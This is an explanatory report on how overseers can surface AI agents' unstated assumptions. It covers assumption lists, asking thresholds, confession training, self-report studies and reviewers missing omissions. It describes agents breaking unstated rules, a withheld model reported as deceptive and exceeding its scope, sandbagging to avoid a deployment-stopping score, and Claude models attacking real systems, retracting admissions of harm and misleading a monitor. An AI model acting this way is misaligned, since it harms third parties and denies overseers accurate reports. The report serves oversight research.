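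The notice should appear beside the decision it concerns, each time the decision comes up. People in the house-price experiment saw theirs 24 times in one sitting, but the manager would see hers on every cold night for years and may stop reading it. The town could print it only on nights when frost is likely enough for water to matter.

Some facts are hard to put into a notice. A doctor may sense a patient's mood without being able to say how. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which asking people to write down their criteria led them to use ones that were easier to explain but less reliable. It may be safer to remind the doctor that the software has no information about mood than to require a score for it. Even the reminder carries some risk, because doctors may read patients from their own background more accurately than other patients, and drawing attention to mood could make that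 bias worse.

The town can write its notice once because the gritting system uses the same inputs every night. An agent that chooses its own sources and fills in missing instructions as it works would need a new list of assumptions for each task.

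## Showing the assumptions in an agent's plan and report

In an assumption list, an agent states the choices it made where its instructions did not specify what to do. Agents more often give the user a log of their steps, such as the pages they opened and the buttons they clicked, with screenshots and a summary. A log can run to many screens and still leave out the choices that matter most to the user.

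### What a log of steps leaves out

Suppose a parent asks an agent how much a family pass to an aquarium would save two adults and a five-year-old over four visits in a year. Day tickets cost $40 for an adult and $30 for a child, and the pass costs $300. Four visits on day tickets would cost $440, so the agent reports a saving of $140.

The parent's request didn't cover several things that affect the price, so the agent settled them itself.

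| Silent point | What the agent assumed | What else could be true | Result in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the family lives | Outside the state | They live in the state, and residents get $15 off each day ticket | The pass costs $40 more than day tickets |
| Days of the visits | Weekdays | They go at weekends, when an adult ticket costs $50 | The pass saves $220 |
| Guests | None | A grandmother comes every time, and a pass that admits her costs $60 more | The pass saves $240 |

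The log would show that the agent opened the ticket page, read the prices, opened the membership page, read the pass price and did the subtraction. Every entry would be true, but none of the three assumptions would appear. The agent treated the family as non-residents by leaving a box unticked, and logs don't record boxes an agent leaves alone. They also have no entries for sources it never opened or a cheaper pass it never considered. To find these gaps, the parent would have to work out what else the agent could have done, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

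An agent may make different assumptions about the same fact on different websites. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent that consistently assumed the user was a Washington resident when it looked up a Seattle children's museum, which shows all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed the user was a non-resident when it looked up the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box.

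The user can't settle everything in advance either. The agent in these studies shows its plan before starting and lets the user edit it, but many choices come up only when the agent reaches a particular page. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results.

### Three studies of what reviewers notice

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

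In the first study, people used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was a real version of the aquarium question, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Three people noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and they wanted different calculations to allow for it. Only two learned that the agent had assumed they weren't Washington residents, one because the system mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

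The log was sometimes wrong as well as incomplete. In a food-ordering task, it listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" display gave a written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display gave a checklist of requirements that a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct.

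| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Accuracy was highest with the specification display, but each display had its own three tasks, so the specification display's tasks may have been easier. The samples were also tiny. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

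When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan can produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. For the aquarium question, looking up the day prices and the pass price and then subtracting is a good method, but it gives the wrong result if the agent guesses the youth price. A flowchart draws attention to the method and hides how well the agent carried out each step.

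Supporting evidence had a similar effect. Some people accepted a wrong answer because they could see a source for everything they thought to check. One participant said of agents' citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". Participants praised the assumptions for showing what other options existed, and one preferred the specification display because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Others found that display hard to follow without the sequence of steps, and they went back to the full log more often than people using the other displays.

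For the third study, the researchers therefore combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant step and screenshot, and a mark on each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

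| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but apparently didn't catch more of them. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers when they had only the log. When people missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment with the new display than with the log alone. The study had 12 participants, so all of these estimates are rough, and only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero.

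Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. The display showed a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the agent was wrong. The list could also reassure people, as the flowchart had. One participant went through the planning steps, requirements and assumptions, decided that each made sense, and concluded that the answers were correct.

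The study was a better test of the checklist than of the assumptions. Participants had to imagine they had set the tasks, and every task had a single correct answer. A parent who lives in Seattle would immediately see that "assumes you are not a resident" is wrong, but a participant imagining a family has no facts to check it against. Several participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study.

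### Which missing instructions do the most harm

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when part of their instructions is unclear or missing. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made one part of each task's instructions ambiguous or removed it. That part could be the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent must not open). They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions). They judged all 20,160 runs against the complete instructions.

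| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked the user a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not reported |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents failed to finish most often when the goal was missing, but an overseer can usually see that the work isn't done. Missing constraints are more dangerous because agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but almost always broke a rule they hadn't been given. The researchers deliberately supplied tools that gave access to forbidden data, so the 4.7% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Agents can't be expected to guess every unstated rule, but they could have asked what they were allowed to do, and they asked a question in only about one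 run in twenty.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so some runs went unfinished because the agent was sensibly waiting for a reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This raised the share of runs that finished the task within the constraints from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents seem to ask mainly when they are stuck, and a missing constraint doesn't stop them from carrying on.

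When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to get agents to ask more often by changing the harness, without training a new model.

An agent's finished work may not show that it broke a rule. In one task, a DeepSeek model wrote an access-log report 12 times, using two harnesses and either complete instructions or ambiguous constraints. The 12 reports were identical, but the agent had broken the constraints in five runs, for example by opening secret security data. The harness's record of the agent's actions revealed this, so an assumption list should accompany such a record, not replace it.

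### Answering a different question

Missing instructions can also change which question an agent answers. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and reworded any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information. Most often this was the scope, such as a place or time period (45% of those cases), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

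Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets. They gave the shortened questions to three agents and scored each report on how well it answered the original question. Removing all three kinds of information cut the scores by 60% to 65% on one test set and by 26% to 53% on the other two. But the agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before.

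One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsil surgery, the agent focused instead on bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Someone who had tonsil patients in mind could check every citation and find nothing wrong.

Lower scores are expected, since an agent can't reliably answer a question it hasn't received, but the lack of warning is a bigger concern. When all three kinds of information were removed, 48% to 93% of the agents' reports showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap, depending on the agent and the test set. The agents asked the user for clarification in 0.2% to 18% of cases. All three ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so current agents may do better. Models also sometimes recognise an ambiguity without asking about it, but why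 they do this is a separate question.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve the reports. In three of the four conditions, reports in which the agent stated one lost more points than reports in which it showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the more serious gaps and miss the mild ones. If so, the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also don't measure the main benefit to the reader. When the researchers replaced the name of a particular species with "a fungus", the agent said it would cover two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But a user who had that species in mind could see from this statement that the agent had misunderstood.

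Some omissions did no harm. The answer to a question about treating moderate-to-severe eczema got a perfect score whether or not the question included the words "moderate-to-severe". An agent that asked about every such detail would waste the user's time.

An agent can also replace the goal with something easier to measure, as the developers of the gritting system did when they settled for police reports. Developers make that choice once, and a reviewer can look for it in the model card, but an agent could make a new substitution during any task.

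There is little direct evidence on how often agents do this, or how often they tell the user. The estimated youth price is a small example. The agent guessed a figure it couldn't find, and half of the people affected didn't notice. The research agents also tended to drift to a broader question than the user had in mind. But none of the three studies, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, measured how often agents swapped one metric for another. Some of the tasks in the Huang study gave agents the opportunity, including one that replaced a request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary.

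### A model held back over its reports

OpenAI has treated poor reporting as one reason not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what the user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

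Neither article gives scores, so the size of the problem is hard to tell. But a model that misreports what it did can't be trusted to list its assumptions honestly, so the overseer would have to check the list against the harness's record. The overseer can use that record to catch a false claim about an action, but not to find out which alternatives the model considered.

### What to list and when to ask

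An assumption list should begin with the question that the agent answered, including what it measured if that differs from what the user asked for. It should then give the choices that could change the user's decision, along with what would happen if each were wrong. After those come any facts the agent looked for and couldn't find, with whatever it used instead, and then any sources or options it left out. It should also name any data or systems the agent used that the instructions didn't mention. For the aquarium pass, the agent might write:

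> The family pass saves $140 over four visits if you live outside Washington. For Washington residents, day tickets are $40 cheaper than the pass.
>
> I couldn't find the child's ticket price on the aquarium's site, so I used $30 from a travel site. The pass would be cheaper even if the child got in free.
>
> I assumed weekday visits and no guests. Weekend visits or a guest would make the pass a better deal.
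>
> I did not look at passes that cover several attractions.

Residency comes first because it is the only assumption listed that could reverse the recommendation. A log would list it at the point when the agent reached the ticket page. The note also has no ticks, and it lets the reader judge each assumption without trusting the agent's verdict on its own work. In a real interface, each line would link to the page or log entry behind it. The user should also be able to correct an assumption and have the agent redo the affected work, as some participants in the third interface study requested.

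The plan should include the same list, so that the user can correct the assumptions the agent already knows it is making. The final report should add the choices that came up during the work.

Whether the agent should stop and ask depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the chance that an assumption is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on it and it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

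p × L > c

Suppose the agent is about to buy the pass, which is non-refundable, and there is a one-in-three chance that the family lives in Washington. A wrong guess would cost them $40, so asking saves about $13 on average, which is probably worth a ten-second question. The choice of pass doesn't depend on whether they go on weekdays or weekends, so L is zero for that assumption and the agent can just list it. If the parent wants only an estimate, L is small for residency too, because she can correct the assumption in the first line of the note before spending anything.

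The best time to ask is therefore just before an action that depends on the answer and that the user can't easily undo. Huang and colleagues also recommend that harnesses let agents ask questions before actions that depend on the answers. In one of their runs, an agent told to work on a shared folder's permissions listed its tools, read the policy and asked which configuration the user wanted before changing anything. Participants in the first interface study liked such questions, and two wanted the agent to ask all its questions at once.

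The formula works poorly for missing constraints, because an agent that has never considered a rule will put the chance of breaking it close to zero. The harness could therefore make the agent ask, whatever its estimate, before it opens private data, spends money, deletes anything or contacts anyone, unless the instructions clearly allow it. Users can avoid many of these interruptions by stating at the start what the agent may open and change.

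## Asking a model what its own framing leaves out

A model can list only the assumptions it has noticed, and it may not list all of those. The overseer can also ask it directly what it left out. Whether that helps depends on three things researchers can test separately: whether the model detects a gap, mentions it unprompted, and reports it when asked.

In a made-up example, the gritting agent prepares 100 lists, each with one gap in its framing. It detects 60 of the gaps and mentions 6 of them unprompted. When the manager asks what is missing, it reports 48. Training the agent to be more forthcoming could raise that to 60, but wouldn't help with the 40 gaps it never detected.

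A question can make a model look for a gap it would otherwise have missed, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had detected the gap before it was asked.

### What models fail to detect

A model can miss a gap because the task resembles one it knows. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) gave two older models the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known game in which two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect and their choices determine their prison sentences. Ong then swapped the prison sentences attached to the two words, so a player following the stated rules should have swapped choices too. When the prompt named the game, both models cooperated in the first round of all 20 runs, whichever rules they had. When Ong called the choices X and Y instead, GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, picked Y in 5% of runs under the usual rules and 100%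 under the swapped rules. Every prompt included the full rules, but the familiar names apparently led the models to play the usual game.

Detection also depends on whether anything looks wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents that use software tools. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also treated 26.8% of correct results as a problem, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects general suspicion. A framing gap can be harder to detect than a wrong value, because there may be no value to inspect.

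### Detecting a gap without mentioning it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how much a model detects but doesn't put into words. They trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and write a critique naming the flaw. One of their example critiques was that a summary of a story's setting should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

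The researchers had the model write two answers to each question and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's own judgment of which answer was more likely to be flawed. The other used its critiques, which counted against an answer only if they were valid and, for the summaries, serious in a human reader's opinion. If choosing by judgment yields better answers than choosing by critique, the model may be responding to flaws it doesn't state.

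The judgments did better on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the difference was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the answer is flawed without having found a flaw. The models are very old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment showed that researchers could measure whether a model detects a flaw separately from whether it states the flaw.

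*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) makes a similar comparison using ambiguous questions. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Su and Cardie tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models almost always answered. Even the models most likely to ask what the user meant did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

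"Knowing" may be too strong a word for this. Several models labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so their answers partly reflect a tendency to say yes. The request to judge ambiguity may also have led the models to look for it, which they don't do when answering. Whatever the cause, an overseer who asks about ambiguity will hear about much more of it than one who waits for the model to bring it up.

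Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer. When people explained why a question was ambiguous, they often pointed to its missing scope, which the models cited much less. In the study by Wen and colleagues, scope was also what the researchers most often had to add to their questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful, but they didn't test this.

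Agents sometimes give a partial warning. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied online services that return an empty result when an agent searches with a term the service doesn't use. One agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's term was "it". The empty result looked like a search that had worked and found nothing. Agents tried another term in 11 of the 94 runs that ended this way, and never recovered the records. In 41% of cases the agent falsely told the user there was nothing to find, and in 28% it did so without hedging. Most replies contained some caution, but a vague caution leaves the user to find the problem with less information than the agent had.

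### Listing the unknowns for the model

If models rarely mention what they lack, the developer can give them a list of unknowns. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) did this for assistants that give personal advice. They named their list the Severance Schema after a television series in which people's working selves know nothing about their lives outside work. Its six categories are the user's body and health, time pressures, the real-life consequences of the decision, personal history, roles such as parent or employee, and feelings. Each category contains either facts about the user or the word "unknown".

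The researchers tested five models on 30 requests for advice from 10 invented people. For each request, they listed in advance which missing facts could matter, such as a heart condition for someone who wants to train for a marathon. Another AI model then judged the replies. The table gives the range across the five models.

| What the model received | Missing facts it named per reply | Replies with invented facts | Replies with harmful advice |
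|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 to 2.6 | 0% to 1.0% | 4.7% to 19.0% |
| The request and the schema, all unknown | 3.5 to 5.8 | 0% to 0.3% | 1.0% to 10.3% |
| The request and some facts about the user | 1.1 to 2.2 | 3.7% to 11.7% | 2.0% to 13.0% |
| The request and the same facts, in the schema | 2.9 to 4.2 | 1.7% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 9.0% |

When a model had only the user's request, adding the schema at least doubled the number of missing facts it named. But all five models named fewer missing facts when they had some personal information about the user than when they had none, and they invented more. In one case, a 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer asked for a letter telling his doctor that he would refuse recommended vaccines. Given only the facts about him, the model noted the cancer and wrote the letter, but when the same facts were in the schema, it held the letter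 back and asked what his oncologist had advised.

The two halves of the schema worked better together than either did alone. Blank slots marked "unknown" didn't specify what kind of fact to look for, and category names without the "unknown" label didn't reliably prompt the model to look.

A model could score well on this test by reciting irrelevant unknowns, so Litvak and Liu also checked whether its questions were worth asking. They answered the questions from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and had it reply again. The usefulness of its advice rose by 0.27 points on a five-point scale with the schema and fell by 0.11 without it. In the first reply, however, the schema lowered usefulness by about 0.2 points when the model already had facts about the user. All the people were invented and AI models did the judging, so the benefit to real users is less certain.

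The town could try a similar list for the gritting agent, with categories for the target, inputs, cases, options and surroundings. An entry such as "Events on the roads since 4 pm: unknown" would at least give the agent a reason to ask about Mill Lane. But somebody has to think of the categories, and Litvak and Liu tested only gaps in what a model knows about its user.

### Training a model to confess

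A list of unknowns won't help much if the model has learned to hide its shortcomings. Developers usually train a model with a reward that combines correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, so an answer that hides a shortcut may score better than one that admits it. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the company describes a way to reward the admission separately:

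1. The model answers the user, and training rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession, a second output that reports on the answer. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate AI judge scores the confession only for honesty, by checking whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
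4. Training uses that score only for the confession. An admission can't lower the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the model won't learn to deceive the second judge too. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that cheated can instead point to the trick, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

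One experiment supports this. OpenAI trained a model on writing tasks with strict word counts, using a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on a range of evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. Judging by the wording, this seems to be a share of all cases, not just of those in which the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

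In the January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken, where before it had often expressed only uncertainty. Results on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) appeared to get worse. Most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out what an overseer would particularly want to know, that it did so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment.

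*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honesty training separate from the model's normal work by putting it in an add-on. The developer switches the add-on off while the model answers, so it can't change how the model does the task. OpenAI's method instead trains the same model for both outputs.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about lying, but it seriously limits the use of confessions for finding framing gaps, many of which the model doesn't represent at all. If the town tells the gritting agent to rank streets by expected police reports and it does so correctly, the agent will honestly report that it followed the instruction, even though the footpath outside the care home still ranks near the bottom. The judge couldn't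 correct the omission either unless it knew about the pedestrians.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions in a confession without revealing problems that people didn't know to ask about. They think such problems may be more likely to appear in the model's chain of thought, which is less structured.

Confessions should be more useful for gaps the agent knows about. If it read that the market was moving to Mill Lane and kept the usual plan anyway, its confession should list that under judgment calls. If it left out the salt shortage to get the list approved, confession training gives it a reason to admit that.

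### Models that Anthropic told were in a simulation

Four incidents at Anthropic show how hard it can be to learn what a model has noticed, even with a complete record of its work. In cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had given them access, and they took harmful actions against real companies' systems. The false assumption in the framing came from the people running the exercise.

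Anthropic first reported in July 2026 that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revises that view. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet it was using was real, including real domains and outside companies' automated scanners. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that its plan would not be acceptable if so. In the next step, it decided that it was probably in a simulation. It described the real domains as a sign of a very elaborate simulation and treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise. In five places, it noted that its next step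 would work whether the internet was real or not.

Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the preceding work. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation and not addressed the question for the rest. The comparison mixes two effects, because the copies lacked the context and were also asked a direct question, while the original model was only writing down its reasoning as it worked.

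Asking the model in context didn't reliably reveal what its framing left out. Anthropic paused replays of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. Later in the work, the figure fell close to zero for long stretches. When the model did admit a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

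A truthful answer might not have changed what the model did, either. When Anthropic added stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, just before it committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped taking the original route only when it was told unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet.

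The gap was different for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation didn't cover them. The second question was much more useful because it concerned a particular fact, but it was also leading, so the model may sometimes have agreed out of deference.

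None of the models is reported to have alerted anyone that it might have reached real systems. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no person replying between actions. An internal research model stopped attacking one company after recognising it as real, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise because it had accidentally made the task impossible, but the command for abandoning it didn't work.

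Giving a model a way to stop and explain may therefore help. In another replay, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target, long before it reached anyone else's systems.

Mythos 5 may not have meant to mislead anyone. These exercises are often realistic, Anthropic had assured the models that this one was a simulation, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence showed. They found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, although readings of its internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it didn't express. Either way, its statements were a poor guide to the evidence it had. They also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could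 read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

Newer models did better on the same questions. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged nearly every time that the reasoning in the transcripts was biased. However, they were assessing another model's work and might be less likely to acknowledge bias in their own.

### How wording changes the answers

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't read the reply. Less relevant wording can also change a self-report. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible data-entry task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool was described as clearing strain and restoring the model to a neutral state, but it did nothing to the task. After using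 it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were told to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

Szeider measured reported strain, not reports of missing information. But in the same way, an agent could plausibly become more confident that its list is complete after running a tool called "completeness check" that checks only the spelling of street names.

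Stated confidence in a factual answer is steadier. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. The models' confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rewording the request for confidence while keeping the answer fixed moved the stated confidence across a cut-off of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers. Asking for the answer again was a weaker check. For six of the 17 wrong answers, three further attempts all repeated the mistake. Asking the gritting agent the same question four times could likewise produce the same incomplete list each time.

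Models are much worse at describing their own habits. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a policy, then compared the predictions with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking the same models about capable AI agents in general gave a correlation of 0.16. Even when models saw the exact test questions, predictions about themselves (0.24) did no better than predictions about AI agents in general (0.28). Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviours 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

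### Questions to ask and how far to trust the answers

These results favour questions that ask for something the overseer can check. The roads manager might put these to the gritting agent:

| Question | How to use the answer |
|---|---|
| For each of these, give what you know and its source, or write "unknown": what the town wants from the list, what has changed on the roads since 4 pm, which conditions your records don't cover, what else we could do tonight, and what you are assuming about the lorries and drivers. | Follow up the unknowns that could change the list. Check the source of anything the agent claims to know. |
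| What have you seen that doesn't fit what I told you about this task? | Look at the evidence itself before reading the agent's explanation of it. |
| Which instruction allows you to do this? Quote it. | Find the quotation in the instructions. If it isn't there, treat the action as unauthorised. |
| Which instructions did you not follow, and where did you have to make a judgment call? | Take an admission seriously. Give a denial less weight, especially if the developer hasn't trained the model to confess. |
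| What would an AI agent doing this job be likely to leave out? | Use it as a list of things to check, not as an account of what this agent did. |

The manager should ask before the agent takes any step she can't undo, and ask again during long tasks. Mythos 5's answers became less candid after it had committed to a plan, so she should give an early admission more weight than a later retraction. For important decisions, she can show a fresh copy of the model the raw evidence without the original agent's reasoning. She should also tell the agent that it may stop and report a problem, and make sure the command for doing so works.

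A specific answer is useful even if she doesn't trust the agent. If it says it has no reports of water on the road, she can think about what she saw on Mill Lane. It doesn't matter whether the agent had already noticed the gap or came up with it when she asked.

"Nothing is missing" is much weaker evidence. Suppose we add 100 complete lists to the 100 lists with a gap from the earlier example. The agent reports a gap in 48 of the incomplete lists and, by mistake, in 27 of the complete ones. Of the 125 lists for which it reports nothing missing, 52 have a gap, so the chance of a gap has fallen only from 50% to about 42%. If the gap is a burst main that the agent has no record of, its answer shouldn't lower her estimate at all.

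## Using a second model to look for omissions

When an agent reports that nothing is missing, the overseer can ask a second model to review the work. The second model hasn't committed to the plan, so it may raise a problem that the first one would explain away. But models are much better at finding errors than omissions, because to notice an omission, the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the text.

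Suppose the town has 200 streets and the gritting agent lists 50 of them. A reviewer who works down the list will reach Station Road if it is there by mistake, and can ask whether it needs salt. But if Mill Lane was wrongly left off, nothing on the list will prompt the reviewer to ask about it.

### Why even a perfect judge can miss an omission

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. Let V be all the candidates, S\* the ones that belong on the list, and Ŝ the list somebody wrote. The reviewer has a judge that always answers correctly when asked whether a particular candidate belongs to S\*. But the reviewer can ask only about candidates it can name, has fewer questions than there are candidates not on the list, and doesn't know how many belong.

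Every wrong inclusion is in the list Ŝ, so a reviewer can find them all by asking about each entry. But suppose two possible truths, S₁\* and S₂\*, agree about every entry in Ŝ and differ only about candidates outside it. Questions about the entries get the same answers in both cases, so the reviewer can tell the two apart only by naming a candidate on which they differ. The reviewer can therefore remove every wrong inclusion and still be unable to certify that the list is complete.

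In the gritting example, the reviewer can check the list with 50 questions. With 100 more, it can check 100 of the other 150 streets, but Mill Lane may be among the 50 that remain. If the reviewer were told that exactly 51 streets needed salt, it could work out that one was missing, but not which one.

The town has a register of its streets, so it could settle the matter with another 50 questions. Nobody has a register of everything that could matter on an icy night, which makes framing gaps harder to rule out than missing streets. The argument also applies to human reviewers. A reviewer may still think of the right candidate through luck or experience.

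Repeated review can therefore make a list more accurate without making it more complete. If each round only removes wrong entries, the share of correct entries rises, but nothing missing is added. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a system that wrote school test questions and reviewed its own answer keys. Among the faulty keys, 316 left out a correct answer and 33 included a wrong one. This ratio is a rough indication at best, because the commercial evaluator that diagnosed the faults repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts when it rechecked the same kind of question.

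### Planted errors and planted omissions

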